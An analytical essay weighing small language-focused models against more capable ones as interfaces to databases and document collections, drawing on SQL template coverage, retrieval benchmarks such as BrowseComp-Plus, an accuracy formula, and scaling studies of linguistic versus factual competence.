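Li, Mimno and Jo (2026), in *Are LLMs Overkill for Databases?*, question whether databases need a model that can write any possible query. They apply the general argument for less capable models to databases. If most questions lead to a limited number of query forms, a system could fill in templates, which would cost less than generating queries freely and be easier to audit.

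One study collected 20,489 queries over 376 databases and replaced names and values with placeholders. In the looser of its two schemes, a query for employees with salaries above 50,000 becomes "SELECT variable FROM variable WHERE variable > num". Queries that reduce to the same text share a template.

| Share of queries covered | Templates needed | Share of all templates |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7 | 0.15% |
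| 50% | 140 | 3% |
| 70% | 605 | 13% |
| 90% | 2,565 | 56% |
| 100% | 4,587 | 100% |

In Li and colleagues' table, the top 13% of templates cover 70% of the queries, and covering 90% takes more than half of the templates. This contradicts their introduction, where they write that the top 13% account for 90%. A team could write and check the 605 templates needed for 70% coverage, but a system limited to them would fail on three questions in ten. Reaching 90% would take another 1,960 templates.

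The last tenth is worse still, with 2,022 templates for about 2,050 queries, so nearly every query has its own template. The Good–Turing estimate, a standard statistical rule, uses the share of items that appear only once in a sample as the chance that the next item will be new. By that rule, about one new query in ten from the same sources would fit none of the 4,587 templates. The true number of templates needed may be somewhat lower, because SQL allows several ways to write the same request and Li and colleagues did not merge them.

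A more serious limitation is that none of the queries come from logs of what a company's staff asked. About 87% are from BIRD and an older benchmark, Spider 1.0. Claude Sonnet 4.6 generated another 10% for sample schemas, and the rest come from two smaller benchmarks. This could bias the result in either direction. Benchmark writers look for variety, whereas a sales team may want the same five figures every Monday and might need only a few dozen templates.

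Available evidence suggests, however, that company queries are longer and more complex. *Tursio Database Search* (Jain, 2026) compared the lengths of SQL queries and the questions behind them. On BIRD the two are about equal. In the production logs of Tursio, a database search vendor for which Jain was a consultant, some queries were 30 times as long as the question, and in one part of BEAVER the ratio reached 55. Li and colleagues found that queries do not keep getting more complex as databases gain tables, but their databases average only eight tables.

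Templates would not prevent the errors in the leave example either. COUNT(*) and COUNT(DISTINCT ...) both appear in ordinary templates, and something still has to choose between them, match "parental leave" to PL and account for the cancelled request. Li and colleagues acknowledge that they assume the right tables and columns in their coverage figures. But an administrator can test each template before anyone uses it and attach a fixed plain-language description, such as "counts each employee once, approved leave only". A question that fits no template could go to a larger model or to a person who writes SQL.

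## The case for a model that supplies little beyond language

With templates, a model would choose a form and fill in the blanks, and it could add almost nothing of its own. Some researchers want similar restraint from any model that stands between people and their records, whether those records are tables or documents. Their argument has four premises:

1. The database holds the facts. (A document collection such as the company handbook counts as a database here.)
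2. The interface has only to understand the question and restate what the search or query found.
3. Any further ability gives the model material with which to replace, embellish or reinterpret the record.
4. Fluent wording hides the change from the reader.

The conclusion is that the model should have linguistic competence and as little extra capability as possible.

The premises come from three papers with somewhat different aims. *Towards Fundamental Language Models* (Collado-Montañez, Ureña-López and Montejo-Ráez, 2025) proposes a compact model that serves as the linguistic interface of a larger system, while external tools retrieve the facts. The design is also meant to save energy and reduce bias. *Even Small Reasoners Should Quote Their Sources* (Langlais, Chizhov and colleagues, 2025) introduces the Pleias-RAG models and objects to an "authority problem" in which an ordinary model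 acts as a source of knowledge in its own right, causing friction with the professionals who use it. If the facts stay in an external memory, an organisation can vet its sources and correct a mistake in one place. *OCC-RAG* (Savkin, Goncharov and colleagues, 2026) requires that what a model memorised in training not override the text it is given.

*Dissociating language and thought in large language models* (Mahowald, Blank and colleagues, 2023) supports the claim about fluent wording. It describes the common fallacy that whatever is good at language must also be good at thinking, and notes that people attributed intelligence even to Eliza, a very simple chatbot of the 1960s. Someone who reads a smooth sentence about parental leave may likewise assume that it rests on sound knowledge. This is plausible, but it gives no reason to prefer the less capable model. Fluency is part of linguistic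 competence, which everyone in this debate wants to keep, so if a small model misread the handbook, its mistakes would be just as hard to notice. It is a better argument for making answers easy to check, for example by putting short literal quotations from the source inside the answer, as the models built by Langlais and colleagues do.

The claim that an interface only has to understand and restate text is more accurate for a handbook than for a data warehouse. Many of the failed queries on BEAVER had mistakes in grouping and ordering, and better vocabulary or grammar would have done little to prevent them.

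Most of the weight falls on the claim that further ability gives the model material for errors. As worded, it concerns opportunity. A model that could replace the record may never do so, and the same ability may prevent other mistakes. Suppose that a model with language alone gets a share $w$ of questions wrong. A more capable model corrects a fraction $r$ of those wrong answers and spoils a fraction $s$ of the right ones. Its error rate is $w(1-r) + (1-w)s$, which is higher than $w$ only if

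$$(1-w)\,s > w\,r$$

If the simpler model gets 10% of questions wrong and the more capable model corrects half of those errors, the capable model is worse overall only if it gets wrong more than 5.6% of the questions the simpler model got right. If the simpler model gets just 2% wrong, that threshold drops to about 1%, so the argument is strongest for simple lookups, where a model with little ability beyond language already does well. If the simpler model mostly fails by declining to answer, while the capable model's new errors are confident and false, each new error could count double, which would lower the threshold in the first case to 2.8%.

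### What counts as language

Collado-Montañez and colleagues define linguistic competence as the capacity to produce and comprehend language, independent of stored facts. They take three components from the Common European Framework of Reference for Languages, the Council of Europe's scheme for describing what language learners can do. Lexical competence is command of vocabulary, including fixed expressions, which lets a reader distinguish the "leave" in "parental leave" from the "leave" in "leave the building". Grammatical competence is the ability to understand and form correct sentences, which lets a reader tell who approves whose leave. Semantic competence covers the meaning of whole sentences and texts. It includes paraphrase, such as matching "time off for a new baby" to "parental leave", as well as resolving ambiguity and interpreting nuance in context.

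Mahowald and colleagues draw a related distinction between formal and functional competence. Formal competence is knowledge of a language's rules and statistical regularities. It is the reason English speakers reject "a days" but accept "a beautiful five days in New York". Functional competence is the ability to use language in real situations, and it depends on four abilities that are not specific to language:

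- formal reasoning, such as logic and arithmetic
- world knowledge, both facts and common sense
- situation modelling, which means keeping track of people, things and events as a text goes on
- social reasoning, such as working out what a speaker intends

The evidence for the distinction comes from the human brain. Scans show a network of areas that responds when people read or hear sentences but not when they do arithmetic or follow computer code. Some people with global aphasia have lost nearly all their language and can still play chess and solve arithmetic problems. People with semantic dementia, by contrast, can still speak but struggle with facts such as the usual colour of a pumpkin.

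Lexical and grammatical competence are both formal. Semantic competence is partly formal and partly functional, because Mahowald and colleagues class the meaning that comes from words and their combination as formal, and general knowledge of concepts as functional. Resolving an ambiguity can require both. In the sentence "Employees with infants may work from home because they need constant care," "they" could grammatically refer to the employees or the infants, and a reader needs some knowledge of infants to tell which. So the definition that Collado-Montañez and colleagues use already includes a little knowledge of the world.

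Some scholars reject the distinction, or at least a sharp form of it. *The Quo Vadis of the Relationship between Language and Large Language Models* (2023) calls a strict separation untenable, arguing that language and thought need not have developed separately in each person even if the two competences use different mechanisms in the brain. Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025), in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, mention other critics, who object that the brain research relies too heavily on one kind of scan. This dispute has limited bearing on the design of a database interface, because whether the brain divides the two cleanly doesn't show whether engineers can divide them in a language model.

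Mahowald and colleagues expect that a system will need both competences to use language as people do, so they do not conclude that a model should have language alone. They suggest joining a language model to separate modules for knowledge and reasoning, and one arrangement they describe works the same way as text-to-SQL. Their account of models' reasoning covers models only up to GPT-4 and is now out of date, but the distinction between the two competences does not depend on it.

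### How extra capability could cause errors

Extra capability comes in three kinds: parametric knowledge, reasoning and a tendency to elaborate. Each could lead to an error by a different route.

Parametric knowledge can replace the record, as when a model answers "12 weeks" even though the company's 18-week policy is in its context. It can also change how a model interprets the record. In a passage that the programmer Simon Willison reproduces, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy complains that coding models kept misunderstanding his program because they had "too much memory" of the usual ways of doing things, which he had not followed. The same thing could happen with a company handbook that uses a term in an unusual sense. If "parental leave" there means only the weeks after maternity leave ends, a model trained on thousands of ordinary uses of the phrase may still read it in the ordinary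 sense, and so cite the right passage but give the wrong answer.

In an interview with Dwarkesh Patel, *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away* (2025), Karpathy explains why the record deserves priority. He calls what a model holds in its weights a "hazy recollection" of its training data and compares its context to working memory. Patel gives figures for Llama 3, which was trained on about 15 trillion tokens. The weights of the 70-billion-parameter version have room for about 0.07 bits per training token. For each token in its context, the model stores about 320 kilobytes of intermediate results, roughly 35 million times as much. The comparison exaggerates the difference, since 320 kilobytes is the size of the store and one word carries far less information than that. It is still a reason to trust the context over the weights, but it doesn't show which a model will follow when they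 disagree.

Savkin and colleagues illustrate such a disagreement with a text that falsely claims Charles de Gaulle became the first president of the United States in 2022. They asked several models who the first president was. Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters answered George Washington, which is true but contradicts the text. Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters followed the text and answered de Gaulle, although it had surely encountered Washington in training too. A Llama model with 1 billion parameters answered Donald Trump. One example cannot show how often models make each kind of error, but this one does not fit the simplest form of the argument, because the largest model kept to the text and the smallest one's limited knowledge did not stop it from making something up. Langlais and colleagues also acknowledge that very small models are more likely to hallucinate (produce false or baseless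 statements) unless they get special training.

Reasoning causes errors in another way, because it can lead to conclusions that the record does not contain. Suppose an employee who works three days a week asks about parental leave. The handbook grants 18 weeks to "employees" and has no rule for part-time staff. A model might infer that the leave shrinks in proportion and answer 10.8 weeks. The arithmetic is right and the assumption is reasonable, but the company may well give everyone the full 18 weeks. Longer chains of inference create more opportunities for error. If each of five independent steps has a 95% chance of being sound, all five will be sound only 77% of the time. This calculation ignores the possibility that a model uses some steps to check others. Savkin and colleagues want their models to reason, but they still removed training examples in which a simple question had produced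 a very long chain of reasoning.

Language models can write more than a question asks for. Langlais and colleagues gave one of their models sources about the life of the chess player Magnus Carlsen and asked who his wife was. The sources did not mention a wife, but the model wrote a general biography when it should have said that the information was missing. Early versions also had trouble giving a short answer to a question about a tax office's opening hours. These models had between 350 million and about a billion parameters, so even small models can elaborate too much. Elaboration does not always add unsupported statements, since a biography can be faithful to the sources and still fail to answer the question.

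Elaboration often brings the other two kinds into the answer. If a model adds "six more than the law requires" to the figure of 18 weeks, it has drawn the legal minimum from its parametric knowledge and subtracted it from 18. A model with the same knowledge that stopped after "18 weeks" would have caused no trouble. A developer worried mainly about such additions could therefore train the model to be brief without reducing its knowledge.

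### Language alone, or language and reasoning

Supporters of a limited model disagree about how much to remove. Collado-Montañez and colleagues come closest to wanting a model that supplies only language. They treat both reasoning and fact retrieval as components that can sit outside the model. They report that factual recall grows faster with model size than language skill does, and take this as evidence that a compact model could do the remaining work.

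Collado-Montañez's 2024 and 2025 doctoral research plans, both titled *Separating Linguistic Competence from Factual Knowledge in Large Language Models*, differ on what a model should keep besides language. The 2024 plan proposed a model that stores no facts but keeps both language understanding and reasoning, "potentially removing all sources of hallucination". The 2025 plan would separate language from "other cognitive capabilities" as well, yet it still describes the resulting models as reasoning engines. It includes an experiment to test whether small models can hand logic puzzles over to external tools or whether the reasoning has to stay inside the model. Its aim for hallucination is also more modest, limited to reducing factual errors. *Towards Fundamental Language Models* similarly cautions that separating language from facts would not guarantee an end to existing problems, but suggests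 it might make them easier to identify.

A second group wants to keep reasoning and remove only the stored facts. Karpathy calls such a model a "cognitive core". He told Patel that training on internet text does two unrelated things, filling a model with knowledge and developing general procedures for solving problems. He would keep the procedures and remove much of the knowledge, because he thinks models rely on it too much. He thinks people's poor memory forces them to look for general patterns. A model, by contrast, can recite a random sequence after training on it once or twice. Karpathy guesses that a good cognitive core might need only a billion parameters. It would detect when it lacked a requested fact and look it up.

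*A Technique of Pure Reason*, an essay published a few weeks before Karpathy first wrote publicly about the cognitive core, makes much the same proposal. It argues mainly from efficiency, since most of a model's parameters are thought to store facts and every parameter adds to the cost of running it. It also argues from safety. If a model must fetch the facts it uses, people can read what it fetched, and this record would be hard for the model to fake because it needs the facts to do the task. This may be the essay's most useful point for a company's auditors, who could see that the system retrieved the leave policy but cannot see what a model recalled from its weights. The essay concedes, however, that nobody yet knows how to train a capable model without also making it memorise.

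In *Can small AI models think as well as large ones?*, the software engineer Sean Goedecke points to how much small models have improved. GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, scored about 44% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, while a much newer Gemma model about 58 times smaller scored about 65%. But MMLU tests general knowledge along with language and mathematics, so the small model may have gained facts as well as skill, which weakens the result as evidence for a cognitive core.

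Goedecke doubts that the idea will fully work. People learn to reason from concrete cases, and he suggests that a model's reasoning may also depend on the cases it learned from, so removing them would remove the skill. He also cites interpretability research by Anthropic in which a small model had a recognisable pattern of activity for "dog", while larger models also had patterns for broader concepts such as "animal" and "pet". If good reasoning needs broad concepts, and these need many parameters, a very small model will reason poorly.

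Langlais and colleagues and Savkin and colleagues also want to keep reasoning in the model. Langlais and colleagues' models, which they describe as "source reasoners" that work with an external memory, analyse the question and the sources before answering. In OCC-RAG (OCC stands for "Optimal Cognitive Core"), Savkin and colleagues want a model that combines facts from several passages, does not let memorised facts interfere, and declines to answer when the passages fall short.

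All of these groups can accept the first premise, that the database holds the facts. But anyone who wants the model to reason has to reject the third premise as it stands, because reasoning is an ability beyond language. The model that wrongly calculated 10.8 weeks for the part-time employee was reasoning from the right passage, and a cognitive core could make the same mistake. Supporters of a cognitive core must hold that reasoning corrects more answers than it spoils and that facts stored in the model do the opposite.

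### Sentences that need knowledge of the world

The main objection in principle is that understanding a sentence often requires some knowledge of the world. Collado-Montañez and colleagues acknowledge this as a limitation of their work, and mention metaphors, cultural references and specialist terms as cases where language and knowledge are hard to separate.

In the test by Langlais and colleagues, the source lists a tax office as open Monday through Friday from 8:30 to 4:30 and closed on weekends and federal holidays. Suppose someone asks whether it will be open on Friday, 4 July 2025. A model with language alone could match "Friday" to "Monday through Friday" and answer yes. The right answer is no, because 4 July is a federal holiday in the United States, but the model would have to know that already, since the source does not list the holidays. On a strict reading of faithfulness, the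 right answer is partly unsupported, because it depends on a fact missing from the context. Most people would still call it a correct reading of the opening hours.

One reply is that the system can look up the missing fact. The phrase "federal holidays" shows what to search for, and the county could add a calendar to its database. Lookup works less well when the wording doesn't show what to search for. Mahowald and colleagues give the example "You're 15, you can't go to a bar." To follow it, a reader has to know that bars serve alcohol and that there is a legal drinking age, neither of which the sentence mentions. A system without that knowledge would have trouble even choosing a search query.

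Karpathy conceded to Patel that a model that looked up everything could not think "in your head", and said it should therefore keep a basic curriculum of knowledge and do without the esoteric. The proposal is then for few stored facts rather than none, and someone has to decide which facts are basic. Public holidays presumably are, but many working adults also know roughly how much parental leave the law guarantees, and that legal minimum is the fact that caused the help desk model's error.

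Savkin and colleagues offer a more workable reply. They want a model to use "implicit world knowledge" to bridge gaps between statements in the context, but not to let memorised facts override the context. Under this rule, the model may use the date of a public holiday to interpret the opening hours, but it must ignore the 12-week legal minimum when the handbook grants 18. The rule is harder to apply when the search returns only the passage on annual holiday. The legal minimum would then fill a gap without contradicting anything in the context, and the employee would still get the wrong number. To avoid this, the model needs judgement as well as vocabulary and grammar. It has to distinguish a fact that helps it interpret a passage from one that stands in for a missing passage, and decline to answer in the second case.

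## The case for a more capable model

Supporters of capable models think that a limited model lacks the judgement to read records well. Suppose an employee types only "How long can I take off?" The model has to infer from an earlier message about a baby that the question is about parental leave, or ask what the employee means. If one passage grants 18 weeks to "eligible employees" and another defines eligibility as six months of service, the model has to combine the two to answer someone who joined last month. If a passage refers to Annex C, the model has to plan another search. If the search returns both a 2021 policy granting 16 weeks and the current policy, the model has to check the dates.

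Proponents of a more capable model accept that it can embellish or override a record, but they argue that a weak model fails in other ways, which a check for additions alone would miss. If a help desk quotes an outdated 2021 policy word for word, it adds nothing to the record, but the employee still loses two weeks of leave. Some questions also require knowledge that isn't in any record. In the tests of table-augmented generation, for example, the model needs to know which schools are in the Bay Area.

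### The model as a reasoning engine

In a March 2023 interview about the launch of GPT-4, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the company's models "a reasoning engine, not a fact database". According to Good Morning America's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says AI will reshape society, acknowledges risks* (2023), he added that the models can also act as a fact database, but that this isn't what makes them special. He hoped they would eventually use the internet and their own reasoning to separate fact from fiction.

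Dan Shipper, a co-founder of the media company Every, heard Altman make the same point at a small event that month and built an argument on it in Every's *GPT-4 Is a Reasoning Engine* (2023). When Shipper asked GPT-4 who Dan Shipper was, it named two companies he had not founded. The same model with web search gave a much better answer. He concluded that progress would depend on getting the right knowledge to a model at the right time, as well as on better reasoning.

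That is a good argument for retrieval, but not for using a weak model. Shipper changed the information and kept the model the same. Supporting a weak model would require giving a weaker and a stronger model the same information and showing that the weaker one does at least as well. GPT-4 was also the most advanced model on the market at the time. Altman singled out reasoning, an ability that the strictest supporters of a limited model want to move out of the model.

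Shipper's claim that training improves a model's reasoning more than its knowledge is doubtful. The essay's evidence for GPT-4's reasoning is a top mark in a school biology exam, which also requires knowledge of biology. The essay's opening story is more useful. In 1894 the astronomer Percival Lowell saw straight lines on Mars through a telescope and reasoned that a struggling civilisation had built canals. Spacecraft images later showed that the lines were an optical illusion. Shipper uses the story to show what happens to reasoning without knowledge. It also suggests a risk for retrieval systems, because Lowell would have been less wrong if he had only reported seeing lines.

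### The same search engine with different models

The *BrowseComp-Plus* experiments come close to the test that Shipper's argument lacks. Every model searched the same documents with the same tool, which returned the first 512 tokens of five documents per query. The models wrote their own queries and decided when to stop. *BrowseComp-Plus* also tested each model without search to measure how many questions it could answer from memory. The results below use the best embedding model as the retriever.

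| Model | Correct without search | Correct with search | Searches per question | Share of evidence documents found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 26.2% | 70.1% | 21.7 | 79.0% |
| o3 | 19.5% | 63.5% | 24.0 | 73.2% |
| gpt-oss-120B, high effort | 3.1% | 42.9% | 18.4 | 52.6% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 2.4% | 36.1% | 10.2 | 50.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 3.9% | 35.4% | 8.7 | 36.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.5% | 28.7% | 6.0 | 35.3% |
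| Qwen3-32B | 1.0% | 10.4% | 0.9 | 7.8% |

With the retriever fixed, the choice of model made a difference of 60 points. Memory accounts for some of it. The high scores of GPT-5 and o3 without search may mean that their training data included these questions. But even if GPT-5 kept every answer it could give from memory, it still answered about 60% of the questions it had missed without search. The same calculation gives 41% for gpt-oss-120B, an open model from OpenAI, and 9% for Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba. (Leaked questions could also have helped GPT-5 to recognise the right document when it appeared, so the calculation does not remove their influence entirely.)

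Most of the difference between models seems to come from searching. The August 2025 version of *BrowseComp-Plus* also tested two models by giving them all the evidence documents for each question. GPT-4.1 answered 93.5% correctly and Qwen3-32B answered 83.3%, a gap of 10 points, compared with 25 when the models had to search. About 6 of those 10 points came from questions whose documents did not fit in Qwen3-32B's context window. A company whose search reliably finds the right pages would therefore gain much less from the stronger model than one that relies on the model to find them.

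The same version of the study separates reasoning from stored knowledge by using the gpt-oss models, which have adjustable reasoning effort. Going from low to high effort raised the 20-billion-parameter model's score from 13.4% to 34.6% and its searches from about 2 to 24 per question, while its weights, and therefore its stored knowledge, stayed the same. At high effort it also beat the 120-billion-parameter model at low effort, which scored 24.9%. This result supports using a small model that reasons well and looks things up. At equal effort, though, the larger model scored 8 to 12 percentage points higher.

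Among newer models, the differences within a family are smaller. Hsu and colleagues ran nine models on the same questions with keyword search. DeepSeek's smaller V4 model scored 68.1% and its larger one 71.4%, while GPT-5.4-mini scored 68.1% and GPT-5.4 scored 73.3%. GPT-5.5 scored 83.1%, well above all of these, but its run cost $292, ten times as much as the smaller DeepSeek model's.

Hsu and colleagues also describe how knowledge can spoil a search. If a question is about a cosy ramen shop near Tokyo station with a red lantern outside, a model may think of Ichiran, a well-known chain, and search for it. In the cases where GPT-5.5 did better than Claude Opus 4.7, it tended to drop a guess that did not match the clues and return to the question, whereas Claude Opus 4.7 often kept searching for details of the wrong candidate. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 69.8%, and its searches returned 81.2% of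 the evidence documents, the lowest share of any model in the test. Both models guessed from memory, so the harm came from sticking with a bad guess.

### One search and a fixed set of passages

Many company systems search only once, so the model can't improve the search. *Less LLM, More Documents* (Ning, Kong and colleagues, 2025) tested this arrangement with five Qwen3 models and a collection of about 22 million web pages. Every model used the same retrieval settings and got eight passages per question. On Natural Questions, the share of exactly correct answers rose with model size, but the gains shrank as the models got larger.

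| Parameters (billions) | Correct, 22 million pages | Correct, 44 million pages |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 16.7% | 19.5% |
| 1.7 | 23.7% | 28.3% |
| 4 | 28.5% | 32.3% |
| 8 | 30.2% | 33.4% |
| 14 | 32.5% | 34.7% |

Doubling the document collection helped the 4-billion-parameter model more than doubling the model's size did. This is useful to a web search service, which can always index more pages. But a company has only one current leave policy, so adding documents helps answer questions about it only if that policy was missing from the collection. Ning and colleagues advise caution in applying their result to company collections.

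They also report that models of 1.7 and 4 billion parameters made the most efficient use of retrieved evidence, ahead of the 14-billion-parameter model. This doesn't necessarily favor a limited model, because a larger one could score lower on their measure even if it read every passage equally well. The measure divides the share of questions that a model missed without retrieval but got right with it by the share of all questions for which some passage contained the answer. A larger model misses fewer questions without retrieval, so it has fewer to correct. Those it does miss are presumably more obscure, so the passages may contain their answers less often.

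Larger models also seem to handle untidy context better. *Recall Is Not Enough* (2026) compared Qwen2.5 models of 3 to 32 billion parameters on questions that require facts from two articles. Software that packed the useful evidence more densely into the prompt helped the small models, but the advantage faded as the models grew. A developer can thus work on preparing the context or pay for a larger model. However, in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Scientific Code Understanding* (2026), accuracy fell as size increased in every model family except Gemma 4, and the choice of family mattered more than size.

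### Records that no model has memorised

The tests so far use public facts, which a capable model may simply remember. *Era by Eon* (Gruenbaum, Porat and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by using generated customer records, support tickets, sales calls and documents for a fictional company. The researchers work for Eon, which developed the benchmark. In each of eight questions, the record that seems to hold the answer is misleading.

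One question is what service credit the company owes a customer. The contract record shows 0%, but in a recorded call a salesperson promises the customer five percentage points for every month in which it has opened an urgent support ticket, up to a maximum of 15. The ticket system lists eleven tickets, including four urgent ones from four different months. That comes to 20 points, so the maximum applies and the correct answer is 15%. A model that faithfully restates the contract record would answer 0%.

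Six models attempted each question three times in each of two agent programs. In the better program, Claude Fable 5.1 got 18 of its 24 attempts right, GPT-6 Astra got 13, and none of the other four got more than 6. Four of the six had scored between 22 and 25 out of 27 on questions that stated their rules openly and let them run code. The large differences appeared only when a model had to doubt the obvious record. The exact scores are uncertain because each comes from 24 attempts on a single fictional company (the 95% interval for Claude Fable 5.1 runs from 55% to 88%), but its lead over the weaker four is large.

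The results give less support to the claim that capable models notice stale sources. Claude Fable 5.1 chose correctly between two conflicting sales records in all six attempts, but it had the help of a field that named the authoritative system. Two other questions had no such label. In one, the models had to notice that an old project plan had stopped changing and a new one had replaced it. In the other, they had to work out which of several renewal offers a customer had signed. All the models together got one right answer in 72 attempts. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra made fewer tool calls on these two questions than on any others, and never declined to answer. For a company with an outdated leave policy in its files, labelling or deleting the old version seems safer than relying on a better model.

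### When each case wins

A simple formula shows how the two cases fit together. Let $s$ be the chance that the context holds the right answer. (It has nothing to do with the $s$ in the earlier inequality.) Let $f$ be the chance that the model follows a good context, $g$ the chance that it follows a bad one, and $m$ the chance that its memory is right. Then

$$\text{accuracy} = s\,[\,f + (1-f)\,m\,] + (1-s)(1-g)\,m$$

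When the context holds the right answer, the model can be correct either by following the context or by ignoring it and recalling the answer from memory. When the context is bad, the model can be correct only by ignoring it and recalling the answer. The formula counts only correct answers, so a model gets no credit for declining to answer when it should. *Decide Then Retrieve* (2026) uses a similar breakdown into memory, retrieval and writing.

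In an invented example, a small model follows its context closely and has little stored knowledge, with $f = 0.98$, $g = 0.90$ and $m = 0.3$. A large model relies less on its context and has more stored knowledge, with $f = 0.90$, $g = 0.60$ and $m = 0.7$. If the search succeeds 95% of the time, the small model's accuracy is 0.95 × (0.98 + 0.02 × 0.3) + 0.05 × 0.10 × 0.3, or about 0.938.

| Situation | Small model | Large model |
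|---|---|---|
| Good search, $s = 0.95$ | 0.938 | 0.936 |
| Poor search, $s = 0.70$ | 0.699 | 0.763 |
| Private facts, $m = 0$ for both, $s = 0.95$ | 0.931 | 0.855 |

On public facts, the two models are equally accurate when the search succeeds about 94% of the time. Above that rate the small model leads by at most 1.6 points, while below it the large model leads by more as the search gets worse. On private facts, memory doesn't help and accuracy is $s \times f$, so the small model is more accurate however good the search is.

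The private case may underestimate $f$ for the large model. A model that has no idea of the answer is less likely to override the handbook, so its $f$ might also be close to 0.98. But a model can still be confident in a wrong answer when it doesn't know the right one. The help desk model has never encountered this company's leave policy, but it could still answer with the legal minimum of 12 weeks instead of the handbook's 18.

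With $f$ and $g$ fixed, greater knowledge cannot lower accuracy, because the weight on $m$ in the formula is never negative. Knowledge can therefore lower accuracy only by reducing $f$ or raising $g$, and there is no obvious reason why knowing more should make a model trust bad passages more. Even small changes in $f$ matter. With good search, the large model would match the smaller one's accuracy on public facts if its $f$ were 0.91 instead of 0.90.

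So far the score has measured only correctness. If a company accepts only answers that its records support, a right answer from memory does not count, and the score is again $s \times f$. With poor search, the small model then scores 0.686 and the large one 0.630, because about 0.13 of the large model's earlier 0.76 came from memory. A company that must show where each answer came from may therefore prefer the small model even where the large one is right more often.

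The formula assumes that the success of the search, the accuracy of the model's memory and the model's choice between search and memory are independent. But famous facts are easy both to find and to remember, so memory is probably weakest where the search fails. On Wikipedia questions, *RARE* (2026) found heavy overlap between what a model knew and what the search retrieved in full, and the model's knowledge added nothing to accuracy beyond the retriever's coverage. If the large model's memory were right in only 30% of the cases where the search failed, its lead with poor search would shrink from 6.4 points to 1.6.

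Testers can avoid another part of the problem by choosing which questions to use. The expression $f + (1-f)m$ equals $m + (1-m)f$, so with a good context the model is right if its memory is right, or if its memory is wrong and it follows the context. A test of $f$ should therefore use questions that the model gets wrong without documents, and a test of $g$ should use questions that it gets right without them.

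The invented models also share the same $s$, which is realistic only if the system searches once. When a model writes its own queries, $s$ depends on the model. Suppose that on private facts the small model finds the right record 70% of the time and the large one 95%. The small model then scores 0.686 and the large one 0.855, even though the large one follows its context less reliably and has no useful memory. The share of evidence found varied a lot between models on BrowseComp-Plus, so better searching is probably the strongest reason to want a capable model.

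Whether the large model's other advantages are real depends on measurements of $f$ and $g$. It may not resist bad passages as well as the example assumes. In *Evaluating RAG Reliability under Clean, Misleading, and Mixed Retrieval* (2026), GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 each abandoned more than half of their correct remembered answers when every passage was wrong. But a model can resist bad passages without ignoring good ones. The training method in *Resisting Contextual Interference in RAG via Parametric-Knowledge Reinforcement* (2025) improved resistance to wrong context and kept performance with correct context stable. The formula also leaves out how often a model declines to answer when neither its context nor its memory can be trusted. For the help desk, the most important unknown is $f$, how often a model that remembers 12 weeks will still answer 18 when the handbook it is given says 18, and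 whether this happens less often as models grow.

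## Can language skill be separated from stored knowledge?

A help desk model that had never learned the legal minimum of 12 weeks could not give that figure instead of the handbook's 18. Supporters of a limited model therefore want one that reads as well as current models but stores far fewer facts. Researchers have studied whether such a model is possible by comparing how fast language skill and factual recall grow as models get larger, and by training models to look facts up instead of memorising them.

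### How language and recall grow with size

Collado-Montañez and colleagues tested 23 open models from seven families, ranging from 135 million to about 32 billion parameters. They combined standard tests into three scores.

| Score | Tests |
|---|---|
| Linguistic competence: vocabulary | WiC (does a word mean the same in two sentences?) |
| Linguistic competence: grammar | BLiMP (which of two nearly identical sentences is grammatical?) |
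| Linguistic competence: meaning | RTE and MNLI (does one sentence follow from another?), QQP (do two questions mean the same?) |
| External factual knowledge: using the text supplied | LAMBADA, BoolQ, COPA, MultiRC, ReCoRD |
| Internal factual knowledge: recall | TriviaQA without its documents, TruthfulQA |

They then fitted a straight line to each score against the logarithm of model size:

$$\text{score} = a + b \ln(\text{size})$$

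The slope $b$ was 0.059 for internal knowledge and 0.029 for linguistic competence. Doubling a model's size adds $b \ln 2$ to its score, or about 4.1 percentage points for recall and 2.0 for language. Size explained about 81% of the variation between models in recall, but only about 50% in language. Collado-Montañez and colleagues conclude that language skill levels off, with diminishing returns beyond 5 to 7 billion parameters. For instance, the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 scored 0.691 on language, close to the 0.710 of an OLMo-2 model ten times its size.

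The two largest models' scores also suggest that language skill and recall can vary separately. OLMo-2 scored 0.578 on recall and 0.710 on language, while the Qwen2.5 model of about the same size scored 0.429 and 0.769. Training evidently affects the balance, and a developer could try to shift it further towards language. However, that Qwen2.5 model also had the highest language score of all 23 models, almost 0.08 above the 3-billion-parameter version.

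### What the language score hides

The language score averages three components that behave very differently. Fitting the same kind of line to each one gives the following results.

| Component | Slope | Points gained per doubling of size |
|---|---|---|
| Grammar | 0.000 | 0.0 |
| Vocabulary | 0.023 | 1.6 |
| Sentence meaning | 0.065 | 4.5 |
| Internal factual knowledge, for comparison | 0.059 | 4.1 |

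Grammar did not improve with size, and the smallest model already got 79% of the BLiMP pairs right. Understanding of sentence meaning improved slightly faster than factual recall. The slope of 0.029 is an average of grammar, sentence meaning and vocabulary, in which the three meaning tests share a third of the weight. If all five language tests counted equally, the slope would be about 0.043. An interface to a handbook depends heavily on sentence meaning, since it has to match "time off for a new baby" to "parental leave" and work out whether a rule covers contractors.

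This pattern fits Mahowald and colleagues' distinction between formal and functional competence better than it fits a division between language and facts. Grammar belongs to formal competence, but deciding whether one sentence follows from another often takes some knowledge of the world.

Guessing also flattens the language slope. A model that guesses gets about 50% on WiC, BLiMP, RTE and QQP, and 33% on MNLI, which has three possible answers. Twelve of the 23 models scored within two points of 50% on WiC, the vocabulary test, so it measured almost nothing for them. Random guessing would give a combined language score of about 0.48, so skill can add only about 0.52. Rescaling the scores so that guessing counts as 0 and a perfect score as 1 raises the language slope to about 0.056. The recall slope would rise too, because part of TruthfulQA is multiple choice, but not above about 0.074, since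 the weakest model scored only 0.20. On this scale, recall grows at most about a third faster than language, instead of twice as fast.

Some of the scores probably reflect how well a model copes with a test's format. The 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 got 41% on QQP, which is worse than chance, while the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 got 85%. Gemma 2 is probably better at recognising paraphrases than its score suggests. The slope for sentence meaning may therefore be steep partly because larger models are better at working out what a test requires them to do.

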